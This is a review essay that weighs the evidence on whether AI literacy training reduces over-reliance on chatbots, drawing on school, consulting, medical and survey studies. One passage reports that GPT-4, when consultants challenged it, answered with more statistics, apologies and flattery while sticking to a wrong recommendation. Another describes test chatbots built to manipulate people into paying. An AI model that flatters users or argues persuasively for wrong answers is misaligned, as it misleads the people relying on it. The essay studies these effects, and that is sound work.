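Pupils who took the workshop completed a questionnaire about AI before and after it, with six scales including trust, usefulness and ease of use. No scale changed significantly after correction for the number of tests. Two scales, on general attitude to AI and on its fairness and ethics, rose slightly and narrowly missed significance (both p = .054), so opinions may have changed a little. But reported trust did not clearly fall, even though part of the workshop covered the chatbot's mistakes. Pupils' questionnaire answers were almost unrelated to their final scores, with correlations of .01 for their views of AI and .04 for what they said about monitoring their own thinking.

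After the workshop, the French pupils described AI much as they had before but used it differently. When a course changes only attitudes, the people who take it say they are more careful or better informed but use the chatbot as they did before. Questionnaires alone would have made the workshop look like a failure, though they made the Estonian text look like a success.

One explanation is that the workshop taught a routine. A pupil who has practised asking for what is missing from a vague answer can do so without trusting AI any less. If this is right, practice can change behaviour without first changing attitudes.

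Clerc and colleagues similarly argue that the workshop mainly taught pupils what to do about a bad prompt, rather than how to recognise one, because d′ did not differ significantly between the groups (p = .150). That would fit the earlier study, in which pupils often failed to act on their doubts. But the workshop may have improved recognition too. Each pupil saw only three prompts of each kind, which makes d′ very imprecise, and the taught group's average d′ was nearly twice the control group's. The difference in final scores also stopped being significant once the statistical model included d′ and response bias, as we would expect if better prompt choices explained part of the gain.

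### How far to trust the comparison

Class timetables determined which pupils attended the workshop, so the two groups may have differed from the start. A class with a better science teacher, for example, could have scored higher without any workshop. The groups gave similar answers to the questionnaire about AI beforehand, but that does little to rule out such a difference because those answers did not predict scores.

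Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test, which took place near the end of the school year. Untaught pupils had only one session, and anyone who missed it never entered the study, so similar absences in that group would have gone unrecorded. But taught pupils had to attend twice to be counted, and pupils who attend reliably may also work harder, which could have raised the taught group's scores. The 27 absent pupils would have had to average about 7 out of 20, far below their classmates, to cancel the difference in final scores. A smaller bias could still explain part of that difference.

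Testing pupils two days later was more useful than testing them straight after the lesson, because they had to remember what they had practised. The result doesn't show whether they would still ask follow-up questions a term later, or when doing homework with nobody watching.

A more serious problem is that the experiment mainly measured whether pupils accepted prompts. The researchers wrote the suggested prompts, so a pupil who rejected one was not rejecting an AI's output. The ratings of the chatbot's answers come closer to measuring reliance, but the analysis uses prompt quality as a stand-in for answer quality. In the earlier study, 31% of the vague suggestions still led to good answers, and 16% of the good suggestions did not. A taught pupil could ask more questions and still believe a wrong answer that the chatbot states confidently. Pupils in the experiment learned to question a chatbot,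 which should reduce over-reliance, but the researchers did not count how many wrong answers they accepted.

### Adults who played the part of a language model

Practice can also mean acting out how AI works. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) had 141 American adults spend about 15 minutes playing the part of a language model in training, while 133 others watched a video about the history of AI. The players first chose the most probable next word in a sentence. Next they imitated sample answers, including one that suggested New York was the capital of the United States, to show how bad training data leads to false statements. Finally, they picked whichever of two replies a simulated scoring system ranked higher. Several of the examples involved persuasion or manipulation.

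The players then rated their AI literacy at 55.2 on average on a scale from 10 to 70, compared with 51.4 for those who had watched the video. The largest increase was in how well they said they could explain how AI is trained, which the game had just shown them. But they also rated themselves higher on choosing tools to program an AI, which the game did not cover. Their ratings of how well they could notice or prevent AI's influence on their own decisions did not rise significantly.

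Everyone then talked to one of three chatbots. One asked for a donation to a children's charity, another tried to get money out of people by any means, and the third promoted particular hotels to people booking a trip. The table shows how often the chatbots succeeded.

| Chatbot's aim | After the role-play | After the video |
|---|---|---|
| Donation to charity | 69.2% | 75.9% |
| Money for no particular cause | 26.2% | 32.4% |
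| Booking a promoted hotel | 44.7% | 60.0% |
| All three combined | 48.2% | 59.4% |

Overall, the role-play cut the odds of being persuaded by 42%. The evidence is not strong, because the p-value is .045 after adjustment for people's backgrounds and about .06 for the raw percentages. None of the three falls was significant on its own.

The role-play raised self-rated literacy and reduced persuasion, but the rise in self-ratings did not explain the fall in persuasion. People who rated themselves higher were no harder to persuade, and trust fell by similar amounts in both groups. Fan and colleagues suggest that their questionnaires missed finer changes in how people respond to persuasion.

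It is unclear whether the players became more discerning or only more wary. The share who agreed to pay fell by 7 percentage points for the charity and by 6 for the manipulative chatbot, which looks like general wariness. The amounts paid suggest discernment. Counting people who gave nothing, the charity received an average of about $50 per person after the role-play and $47 after the video, while the manipulative chatbot received about $11 after the role-play and $20 after the video. But only 11 people in each group paid that chatbot anything, and all the money was imaginary.

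The adults practised producing text like a language model, while the French pupils practised questioning one. If people mostly learn what they practise, the role-play should help them more with explaining AI than with deciding when to believe it. The self-ratings are consistent with this, but neither experiment compared the two kinds of practice.

### Practice with the right answers

People may learn little from practice if they never find out whether they were right. In four experiments by Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), described in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, people answered reasoning questions, discussed some of them with an adviser, usually an AI assistant, and then answered again. Some assistants always argued for the right answer and others always for the wrong one.

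When people saw the correct answer after each conversation, the helpful assistants persuaded them 67% of the time and the unhelpful ones 21%. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. People who had talked repeatedly to an assistant that was always wrong showed no sign of noticing. Using a chatbot often is therefore unlikely to teach people when it is wrong, at least on questions they find hard.

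These figures may also overstate how much people learn from feedback. People could ignore an assistant that was always wrong, so they only had to learn how far to trust it. A real chatbot is usually right, so its users need to learn which answers to doubt. When He and colleagues gave people feedback on four questions, two of which the AI had answered correctly, they found no clear benefit.

Schools are well placed to provide better feedback. A teacher can choose questions with known answers, including some the chatbot gets right and some it gets wrong, and then show pupils which answers they misjudged and what they could have noticed.

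The case for teaching by practice still relies on comparing experiments that differ in many other ways. The French workshop lasted two hours, while the Estonian text took four minutes, and the workshop also explained how language models work. To isolate the effect of practice, researchers could randomly assign some classes to a two-hour lecture and others to a two-hour workshop on the same material. Several weeks later, both groups would judge a mixture of right and wrong answers from a chatbot.

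## Consultants given an overview of prompt writing

The French workshop taught pupils to write better prompts and to question the replies. In an experiment at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consulting firm, the training covered prompt writing but not how to question the replies. It clearly failed to protect people from a convincing wrong answer. A popular reading of the experiment is that the training also made people rely on AI too much, but the evidence for this is weaker than it first looks.

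The experiment took place in May and June 2023 with 758 BCG consultants. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, which Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues published in *Organization Science* in 2026, reports the results. Each consultant first did a task without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned them to do a similar task without AI, with OpenAI's GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after an overview of how to write prompts. About half of the consultants (385) developed an idea for a new shoe, which involved 18 small tasks that GPT-4 did well. The other 373 worked on a business problem that the researchers had designed for GPT-4 to get wrong.

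The consultants had good reason to try hard. Taking part counted towards their annual bonuses, and their supervisors learned who had finished in the top 20%.

### Thirty minutes of training, including a warning

The journal article describes the overview as videos and documents about effective ways to use GPT-4, which could suggest that nobody mentioned the model's errors. According to BCG's own account, *How People Can Create—and Destroy—Value with Generative AI* (Candelon, Krayer and colleagues, 2023), the training took about 30 minutes. Consultants learned some best practices, saw them applied to an example, and then tried them with GPT-4 on the task they had just done alone.

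Consultants about to work on the business problem also heard about the pitfalls of using GPT-4 for problem-solving. They saw an example of its reasoning going wrong and were cautioned against relying on it heavily for such tasks.

This warning should have been easier to use than the one in the Estonian text. General suspicion led the Estonian pupils to reject good answers, but the business problem was designed to make GPT-4's first answer wrong, so a consultant who simply distrusted that answer would have done well.

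### A problem most consultants could solve alone

The consultants had up to an hour to write a memo to the head of a fictitious clothing company, recommending which of its three brands it should invest in to raise revenue. They had a spreadsheet of financial data and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed, but details in the interviews pointed to a different brand from the one GPT-4 tended to recommend. Consultants could find the right answer by reading the notes carefully themselves or by guiding GPT-4 through the problem.

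| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Business problem** | | | |
| Correct recommendation | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Average time (seconds) | 2,260 | 1,853 | 1,571 |
| Coherence of the memo (out of 10) | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |
| **New shoe** | | | |
| Quality of the answers (out of 10) | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |

Access to GPT-4 made consultants do worse on the business problem. Both groups that had it gave significantly fewer correct recommendations than the group without it (p < .01 for each).

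Neither lack of ability nor lack of time explains this. Many of the Estonian pupils couldn't solve their puzzles, but 84% of the consultants without AI solved this problem, and those with the overview used an average of 26 of their 60 minutes. Dell'Acqua is quoted in MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can boost highly skilled workers' productivity* as saying that people would "kind of switch off their brains and follow what AI recommends". According to Candelon and colleagues, many participants said informally that they had found GPT-4's reasons very convincing.

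Graders who did not know the correct answer rated how clear, persuasive and coherent each memo was. Among memos that recommended the wrong brand, those written with GPT-4 scored about 1.4 to 1.8 points higher than those written without it. A manager who judged the memos by how well they were argued would have had trouble spotting the bad advice.

The experiment is useful as evidence of how skilled people behave when an often helpful tool gives them a plausible wrong answer. It doesn't show which business problems AI can solve now, because GPT-4 has long been superseded.

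### How strong the evidence against the overview is

Candelon and colleagues write that consultants given the overview did "considerably worse" than those who had GPT-4 alone. They wonder whether the overview made people overconfident in their ability to use GPT-4. This explanation assumes that the overview lowered accuracy, which the experiment does not establish.

Of the 125 consultants given the overview, 75 recommended the right brand, compared with 84 of the 119 who had GPT-4 alone. The gap is about 11 percentage points. Without adjustment, the difference is not significant at the usual 5% level, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 1 point better with the overview to 22 points worse. Dell'Acqua and colleagues adjust the comparison in three different ways for the consultants' backgrounds and earlier performance, and get p-values between .08 and .10. They correctly call the difference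 significant at the 10% level, a looser standard than most researchers use.

If the true gap were 11 points, an experiment would need about 310 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% level. The overview may well have made people less accurate, but chance is still a reasonable explanation for the observed gap. The evidence against a useful improvement in accuracy is stronger, because the confidence interval excludes nearly all improvements large enough to be useful.

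It is harder still to show that any loss of accuracy came from over-reliance. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* attributes the poor results of AI users in general to over-reliance, and the Harvard Digital Data Design Institute's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) does the same, rather than attributing them to ignorance of the task. But both groups with GPT-4 could over-rely on it, so over-reliance explains the gap between them only if the overview made people over-rely more.

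The timing gives some support to this idea. Consultants with the overview finished almost five minutes sooner than those with GPT-4 alone, a statistically significant difference (p = .022). They may have spent less time reading the interview notes, or they may have read them just as carefully and then used GPT-4 more efficiently to write the memo, which was presumably one aim of the training.

Memos by consultants who received the overview scored 0.43 points higher for coherence overall (p = .098), but the advantage appeared only among memos with the right recommendation. Among memos with the wrong one, the group with GPT-4 alone scored slightly but not significantly higher, so the ratings do not support the idea that training helped people write more persuasive bad advice. These two comparisons are less reliable than the overall one because the overview may have affected which consultants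 gave the right recommendation.

The most direct evidence about copying comes from the shoe task. In an earlier version of the paper, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023) measured how many characters people had to change to turn one of GPT-4's replies into their submitted answer. Both groups kept most of the text, and people given the overview tended to keep more. The researchers suggest that the training might have taught people to refine a reply through better prompts until it needed little editing, or that it might have increased their trust and made them more willing to give up their own judgement.

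Answers closer to GPT-4's text also tended to get better grades on that task, so keeping more of the text was a good strategy rather than over-reliance. The same measure would be more revealing on the business problem, particularly if it covered the recommendation separately from the prose around it.

### A small benefit where GPT-4 did well

On the shoe task, the overview seems to have helped a little. Average quality was 5.86 with it and 5.68 without it, a difference of 0.18 points (p = .014). GPT-4 alone raised quality by 1.3 points, so most of the benefit came from having the tool. When product-design experts regraded the answers, the overview's advantage was similar in size but not statistically significant in the unadjusted comparison (p = .070).

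On the shoe task, consultants who had received the overview took about four minutes longer to reach the last question than those with GPT-4 alone, although this difference could be due to chance. The overview therefore did not make people hurry on every task, and those who received it may have spent the extra time improving their prompts.

The results from the two tasks are consistent with a greater readiness to accept GPT-4's output, which helps when the output is good and lowers accuracy when it is bad. That would be the opposite of the Estonian result, though again with no improvement in telling good output from bad. This interpretation is tentative because different people did the two tasks, and better prompts could explain the gain on the shoe task without any change in how readily people accepted the replies.

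### Teaching use and teaching doubt

AI literacy includes knowing how to get better output from a chatbot, for example by giving it context or breaking a task into steps. It also includes knowing when that output is likely to be wrong and how to check it. A single course can teach both skills, but success at teaching one doesn't ensure success at teaching the other.

Suppose an analyst learns to give a chatbot a clear brief and a sample of the report she wants. The reports improve and she makes fewer corrections, so she has good reason to trust the chatbot more on that kind of report. But nothing she has learned helps her notice when the figures leave out a subsidiary, and she may be less likely to check because the last twenty reports were fine.

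Better prompts help most when the question is the problem, as with the vague prompts in the French experiment. The consultants had clear instructions and complete data, but GPT-4 weighed the evidence poorly. Skilled prompting could have corrected that, though people first had to suspect that something was wrong.

BCG's training did try to raise that suspicion, but the warning was a small part of a session on getting good results from GPT-4. The session ended with practice using GPT-4, and Candelon and colleagues mention no feedback on that practice. Consultants could compare GPT-4's answer with the one they had just worked out alone, but if the two differed, they would not have known which was right.

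Even people who doubt an AI's answer can be misled if they check it by asking the AI. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes a follow-up study of 72 consultants who questioned GPT-4's output while working on the brand problem. GPT-4 typically responded with more statistics to support its original recommendation. If they kept pressing, it produced apologies, flattery and further arguments but did not change its conclusion. Fortune (2026) likewise reports that some consultants who asked the AI to check its own work were convinced by its justification of a wrong answer.

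This is a problem for the standard advice to ask a chatbot for its reasoning. The reasoning can expose a visible mistake, but it is much less useful when the chatbot has overlooked something and can still give plausible reasons for its answer. The consultants needed to go back to the interview notes, so Walsh's article recommends checking facts outside the chat. Newer models may respond differently to a challenge, but a model's defence of its own answer is still not an independent check.

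Some consultants avoided the problem by doing the analysis themselves. In *3 ways to use AI*, Walsh describes how the 244 consultants with GPT-4 approached the brand task. About 60% worked closely with GPT-4 at every stage, and 27% handed nearly the whole task over to it. The remaining 14% decided for themselves what they needed to know and asked GPT-4 specific questions, such as the formula for a growth rate. This group gave the most accurate recommendations.

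That doesn't prove that their way of working made them more accurate. They chose it themselves, and people who understood the problem well may have felt less need to hand it to the chatbot. There were also only about 34 of them. Still, it suggests that a course could teach more than prompts and warnings. It could teach people to form a view from the evidence before asking a chatbot for a recommendation.

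Kellogg and Dell'Acqua, two of the researchers, recommend in MIT Sloan's article that organisations give workers time to learn where AI does well and where it fails, with feedback on their performance. The consultants were told that GPT-4 could miss details, but feedback on a few practice cases could have shown them which details it tended to miss.

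## Physicians tested after 20 hours of AI literacy training

In a 2025 trial, errors in ChatGPT's advice considerably lowered the scores of physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training, including practice in judging AI output. Because all of them had taken the course, the trial can't show whether they would have done even worse without it. A similar course might still have protected BCG's consultants better than their own training, which lasted about half an hour and spent little of that time on GPT-4's mistakes.

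### Six cases and three planted errors

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, a computer scientist at Lahore University of Management Sciences (LUMS), ran the trial with colleagues and published it in the journal *NEJM AI*. According to the preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the course covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate AI output critically. The LUMS registry entry for the trial, *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, lists hands-on practice in writing prompts and evaluating content as a condition of taking part.

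The 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients from written descriptions. They could use their normal medical resources and, if they wished, read a recommendation from GPT-4o for each case. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, got error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. The errors were subtle but clinically significant, and the researchers expected trained doctors to be able to identify them.

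For each case, physicians named three possible diagnoses, gave the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. In Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Trust or Verify?* (2025), a reasonable leading diagnosis earned one point and the best one earned two, under a scoring plan the team registered before the trial. Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which group each came from.

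| | Error-free advice (22 physicians) | Errors in three of six cases (22 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Accuracy of the leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% |

In the preprint, the adjusted difference in the reasoning score is 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7), so chance is an unlikely explanation, even with only 44 physicians.

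These averages understate the effect of a single error because they include the three cases in which both groups had good advice. If the groups did equally well on those, an average loss of 14 points across six cases means a loss of about 28 points on each case with an error. NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors, reports that about 70% of physicians in both groups consulted ChatGPT. If the errors affected only those physicians, each error lowered their scores on that case by about 40 points.

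In ordinary use, a good model should get far fewer than half of its recommendations wrong, so the average loss would be smaller. But doctors might also be less watchful if errors were rare.

The test used only part of what the physicians had learned. The researchers had prepared the recommendations, so skill at writing prompts was of little help. The Estonian pupils were similarly limited to judging screenshots. But the Pakistani course also taught physicians to judge output, and they could use that skill on the test.

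### No untrained physicians

Suppose physicians without the course had taken the same test. If the planted errors had lowered their scores by 25 points, the course would have prevented almost half of the harm. If their scores had fallen by 14 points, the course would have made no difference, and if they had fallen by only 8, it would have made physicians more vulnerable. The published result is compatible with all three possibilities.

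The trial is still useful to a hospital that plans to use training as its only safeguard. It shows that physicians had a serious problem even after 20 hours of instruction, some of it about evaluating AI output. It doesn't show that AI literacy courses don't work, because a serious problem can remain even after a course has prevented a lot of harm.

Measuring the effect of the course would take four groups, with trained and untrained physicians each getting either error-free or partly wrong advice. Researchers could then compare how much the errors lowered the performance of trained and untrained physicians. Comparing the two groups with error-free advice would also show whether training changed how well physicians used good advice.

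The researchers would have to decide at random who took the course. Doctors who volunteer for 20 hours of AI training are probably keener on AI than their colleagues and may already use it more. Simply comparing them with doctors who never signed up would mix the effect of the course with these differences.

### Trained physicians with and without ChatGPT

The same team had already run a trial of physicians trained in AI literacy, published in *Nature Health*. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 physicians worked through up to six cases, either with GPT-4o and conventional resources or with conventional resources alone. Those with GPT-4o scored 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for the others. The adjusted difference was 27.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 22.8 to 32.2). Both groups spent about ten minutes on each case.

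That is a very large benefit, but it is the benefit of having GPT-4o, since both groups had taken the training. In the abstract of the talk *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?*, Qazi (2026) credits the 27.5 points to "a structured AI literacy intervention". The trial doesn't support that, because untrained physicians might have gained just as much from GPT-4o, or much less.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the Pakistani physicians would have gained less without the course. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, tested 50 physicians who had not taken it and found no significant gain from access to a language model. Training may explain the difference, but the trials also involved different doctors in different health systems, and the Pakistani physicians without GPT-4o scored so low that there was plenty of room for improvement.

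GPT-4o working alone scored 11.5 points higher than the trained physicians who used it, which suggests that they ignored or failed to ask for some good advice. But according to LUMS, physicians outscored the model in 31% of cases, and Qazi says that these involved warning signs and details of context that the model seemed to have missed. The physicians could probably have scored higher by judging better when to accept the model's answers, as well as by accepting them more readily.

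The low score without GPT-4o also makes the trial with planted errors harder to interpret. Qazi's abstract describes the 14-point drop as relative to "unassisted physicians", but the comparison group could read error-free advice from ChatGPT. On three of their cases, physicians in the other group therefore saw wrong advice and also lacked the correct advice available to their colleagues.

A physician could spot all three errors, reject those recommendations, and still score below the 73.3% average of the group with planted errors. If she worked those cases without help and scored 42.6% on them, like the physicians without GPT-4o in the earlier trial, and 84.9% on the rest, her average would be about 64%.

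This shows that a fall in scores doesn't directly measure over-reliance. It doesn't rule out over-reliance, because the cases in the later trial may have been easier, and a recommendation with one error can still contain useful points. A third group with no AI advice would have helped, because if physicians given wrong advice did worse than that group, the advice misled them.

Another trial did include such a group. *Study* (Solan, 2026), a news report on research in *npj Digital Medicine*, describes a randomised trial in which misleading AI explanations significantly reduced junior medical students' diagnostic accuracy, while correct explanations were not significantly better than none. The effect may not be the same size in practising doctors, who have more knowledge to check an explanation against. But it seems likely that at least some of the Pakistani physicians' loss came from believing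 the errors.

### Wrong information from any source

In a reply to the *NEJM AI* trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu say the trial's result resembles the known effect of wrong information from any source. A doctor who reads the wrong diagnosis in a referral letter might also fix on it and miss the right one.

Research on diagnosis makes this plausible. Kämmer, Hautz and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of interacting with a large language model*, summarise evidence that doctors form hypotheses within minutes of meeting a patient and rarely add others later. Doctors also tend to order tests that could confirm their first idea and to interpret new findings in its favour. An early wrong suggestion could start the same process, whether it came from a chatbot, a colleague or a textbook.

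If the reply is right, "automation bias" is a misleading name for the trial's finding, because the term implies that it matters whether the advice comes from a machine. The trial varied whether the advice was correct but not its source, and it scored physicians' answers rather than how much they checked the advice.

Researchers could separate the two readings by giving physicians identical recommendations, some right and some wrong, under different labels. Half would believe the recommendations came from ChatGPT and half that they came from an experienced colleague. If wrong advice did equal damage under both labels, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu would be right. If it did more damage under the ChatGPT label, physicians would be trusting AI more than they trust a colleague. Wrong advice might also do less damage under the ChatGPT label, if physicians were more suspicious of a machine.

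The distinction matters for course design, though it makes no difference to a patient with the wrong diagnosis. Lessons on how language models invent facts might protect doctors who trust AI too much, but it is less clear that they would help doctors who accept wrong advice from any source. Those doctors might benefit more from practice in forming their own diagnosis first and then looking for evidence against it.

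*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes a study in which both physicians and lay people deferred more to an AI's suggestion when they saw it before forming their own judgement.

### A traffic light beside each recommendation

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) later tested a way to help AI-trained physicians while they read the advice. They gave 72 such physicians six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. This time everyone got planted errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and, beside each recommendation, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. The ratings were averages from three language models of different families.

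Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Everyone had taken the training, but that does not weaken this comparison, which tests whether the cues helped trained physicians. The cues did help, so some of the losses that remained after training were avoidable.

A traffic light gives doctors a reason to doubt one recommendation and accept another, which a general warning can't do. However, planted errors may be unusually easy to detect this way, because the researchers put them into ChatGPT's text and other models had no reason to make the same mistakes. When ChatGPT gets a diagnosis wrong on its own, other models may well give the same wrong answer, and the doctor would see a green light beside it. The physicians were also relying on AI to tell them when to rely on AI, which could be a good strategy but isn't the independent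 judgement their course was meant to teach.

### Medical students after a lecture on AI's limits

Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, piloted a much shorter form of instruction with 185 second-year medical students. The students had a lecture on what AI can and can't do. They then ranked the possible diagnoses for a case on their own, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again.

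Accuracy rose overall. After using the chatbot, 65 students did better, 26 did worse, and the other 94 were as accurate as before. The students who had done worst at first gained most, but they had the most room to improve, and some of them would probably have improved on a second attempt anyway. No group ranked the diagnoses twice without a chatbot, so it is hard to say how much of the change came from AI.

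Students also rated how much the AI had influenced their reasoning. Those who improved and those who got worse both gave higher ratings than those whose accuracy stayed the same. Hayden and colleagues conclude that students did not appear to distinguish reliably between helpful and harmful influence, and consider this consistent with automation bias.

The ratings are weak evidence for that conclusion. A student who changed her ranking after talking to the chatbot should say that it influenced her, whether the change was good or bad. If anything, the students seem to have been fairly good at reporting whether AI had changed their minds. To find out whether the students could tell good influence from bad, the researchers would have had to ask them how confident they were in each change, or whether they thought the chatbot was right.

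The 26 students who got worse are better evidence of a problem, because they had just heard about AI's limitations and had already committed to a ranking, yet still switched to a less accurate one. But they were only 14% of the class, and five students improved for every two who got worse. Without a comparison group that skipped the lecture, there is no way to tell whether the lecture kept more students from getting worse, made no difference, or discouraged some from taking good advice.

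### Why trials leave out untrained doctors

Some researchers leave out an untrained comparison group for practical reasons. Qunaibi, Al-Qaaneh and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Informed AI Use on Clinical Competence*, tested 326 physicians from 39 countries before and after a 90-minute online course. Average scores rose from 56.9% to 77.6%, and the share who passed rose from 6% to 59%. However, the physicians could use GPT-4 only in the second test, so nearly all of the gain could have come from the chatbot rather than the course.

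Qunaibi and colleagues explain that a control group without the course would have been impractical, because physicians took part mainly for the course. Their concern about dropout was justified, since only 326 of the 1,665 eligible physicians finished. A waiting list would solve much of this problem, because everyone would get the course, but a random half would get it after the second test. Both halves would use GPT-4 in that test, so a difference between them would come from the course.

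The physicians also finished the study with more confidence in AI's accuracy, even though the course had told them to evaluate its answers and reasoning critically. Their increased confidence may have been reasonable, since AI seemed to help them so much on the test. But we can't tell from a total test score whether they had also become better at noticing AI's errors.

Kämmer and colleagues planned an experiment in Berlin that does include an untrained group. In their design, 158 fourth-year medical students would each diagnose two emergency cases with either ChatGPT or a recent medical graduate as a coach. Half of the students in each group would first read a short text about common causes of diagnostic error, such as settling on a diagnosis too early, with examples of questions to ask the coach. This design can show whether training helps, and whether it helps more with a chatbot than with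 a person.

This design is less suited to measuring over-reliance. The researchers don't plant errors, and ChatGPT and the coaches answer freely, so their advice can differ in quality as well as in source. The "untrained" students also watch an introductory video about language models, and those assigned to ChatGPT learn that it can hallucinate, so the comparison is between a brief introduction and the same introduction with some extra instruction. Adding prepared recommendations, some right and some wrong, would make this a much better test of what the physicians in Pakistan gained from their 20 hours of training.

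## How knowledge of AI relates to over-reliance and self-assessment

Few experiments randomly assign people to learn about AI. Many more studies measure how much people already know about it, or think they know, and compare this with how they use it. These studies don't show that people who know more rely on AI more appropriately. In some, they follow its advice more than others do, and in some, less. People who rate their own knowledge highly may also overestimate how well they do.

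### Friendly or enemy aircraft

In the largest of these studies, Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,016 adults in Australia, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden, the UK and the US. The samples represented each country's adults, or only its urban adults in China and Russia. Respondents had to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's, using a set of identifying features. (Researchers have also given this task to West Point cadets.)

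Respondents began with five practice rounds, which had clear pictures, no time limit and feedback on each answer. They then did ten test rounds, five easier and five harder. They had only seven or ten seconds to answer each one, and the pictures hid some or all of the aircraft's features.

After giving a first answer, respondents usually saw a recommendation from a "team member", either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. A description said that this adviser either had been extensively tested and trained on such aircraft or was still being tested and trained. Respondents could then keep their answer or switch. In about one round in nine, they got no advice and their first answer stood. The researchers randomized the adviser, the description and whether the advice was correct, so about half of all recommendations were wrong.

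Horowitz and Kahn expected people with no background in AI to distrust it, people with a little to think they understood it and rely on it too much, and people with a lot to know when to question it. To test this, they plotted how often people changed their answers after AI advice against an index of their background in AI, and against each of the index's three parts.

| Measure of background | Switching rate at the lowest score | At the peak | At the highest score |
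|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Whole index | 20% | 25% | 16% |

They interpret the low rate on the left as slight algorithm aversion, the peak as automation bias, and the fall on the right as more balanced use of AI. They compare the pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of people who are worst at something to overrate themselves the most.

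### What the switching rate leaves out

The switching rate combines rounds in which the AI was right with rounds in which it was wrong, so a higher rate could mean more over-reliance, less under-reliance or both. It also includes rounds in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer, which gave them no reason to switch. The AI should have agreed about half of the time, so a switching rate of 25% probably means that people switched in roughly half of their disagreements with the AI.

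It is also hard to say what the right rate would have been. On a question with two possible answers, advice that is wrong half the time is no better than a coin toss, so people lost nothing by ignoring it. But respondents didn't know the advice was this poor, and many had read that the AI was well tested. They also did little better than chance on their own, averaging 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds when guessing would have given 2.5. Someone who can barely do a task has good reason to defer to a system that seems to have passed extensive tests.

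The labels on the curve therefore come more from the theory than from the data. People with the least background switched 20% of the time and are labeled averse to AI, but people with the most switched even less often, 16% of the time, and are labeled as relying on it appropriately.

One result comes closer to measuring how well people tell good advice from bad. Among people who had done badly in the practice rounds, the share of switches to the AI's answer that corrected a mistake was about 50% for those with little background in AI and nearly 70% for those with a lot. The second group may have been better at choosing which advice to take, or their first answers may have been wrong more often. If someone's first answers are wrong 70% of the time and she switches to the AI's answer at random, about 70% of her switches will correct a mistake.

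### Very few people at the top of the index

Familiarity makes up two fifths of the background index and covers whether people had heard or read about AI, for example from friends or in the news. Experience makes up another two fifths and covers whether they had done any programming, and whether they had used a particular application and thought it used AI. Knowledge, measured by two quiz questions, makes up the last fifth. Horowitz and Kahn gave it less weight because the questions were so hard that only 25 of the 9,016 respondents answered both correctly.

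Someone could therefore score 0.8 out of 1 without getting either question right. The index mainly measures contact with AI rather than knowledge of it, which is mainly what a course teaches.

The downward half of the curve depends on very few people. The average index was 0.23, and about three quarters of respondents scored below 0.31. According to the published regression coefficients, switching peaks at an index of about 0.42, so the fitted curve was still rising for most respondents. The fitted rate falls to 16% only at an index of 1, but nobody scored above 0.86, where the rate is about 19%, almost the same as at the bottom of the index. The simple averages, which don't adjust for age, education and other differences, peak near the average respondent instead. So it isn't clear whether the people most ready to switch have average or unusually high background.

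The shape of the curve is also partly due to the method, because Horowitz and Kahn fitted a quadratic, which must fall after its peak. The squared term is statistically significant (p = .018), which is evidence that the relationship is curved. But if switching rose with background and then levelled off, a quadratic could still show a fall at the high end, where there are few participants to constrain the fit.

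Even a well-supported curve would be poor evidence about the effects of courses, because it compares different people. Those near the top write code, follow news about AI and use AI products, and a course doesn't turn its students into such people. Learning the answers to both quiz questions would raise an average respondent's score from 0.23 to 0.43 at most. Taken literally, the curve predicts that she would then switch slightly more often, about 25% of the time instead of 24%. A real course shouldn't be expected to produce that result on this basis, but the example shows that the curve's downward slope is weak evidence of what a course would do.

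### Higher scores and inflated estimates

Knowing about AI might also help people judge how well they have done when using it. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, tested this with 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test. In their first study, 246 people in the United States worked on the problems with ChatGPT and had to send it at least one prompt per problem. In the second, 245 people did the same and another 207 worked without AI. The researchers also added a small bonus for accurately estimating one's own score.

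| | Study 1, with ChatGPT | Study 2, with ChatGPT | Study 2, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved (of 20) | 12.98 | 13.31 | 9.71 |
| People's own estimate | 16.50 | 17.13 | 13.62 |
| Overestimate | 3.52 | 3.82 | 3.91 |

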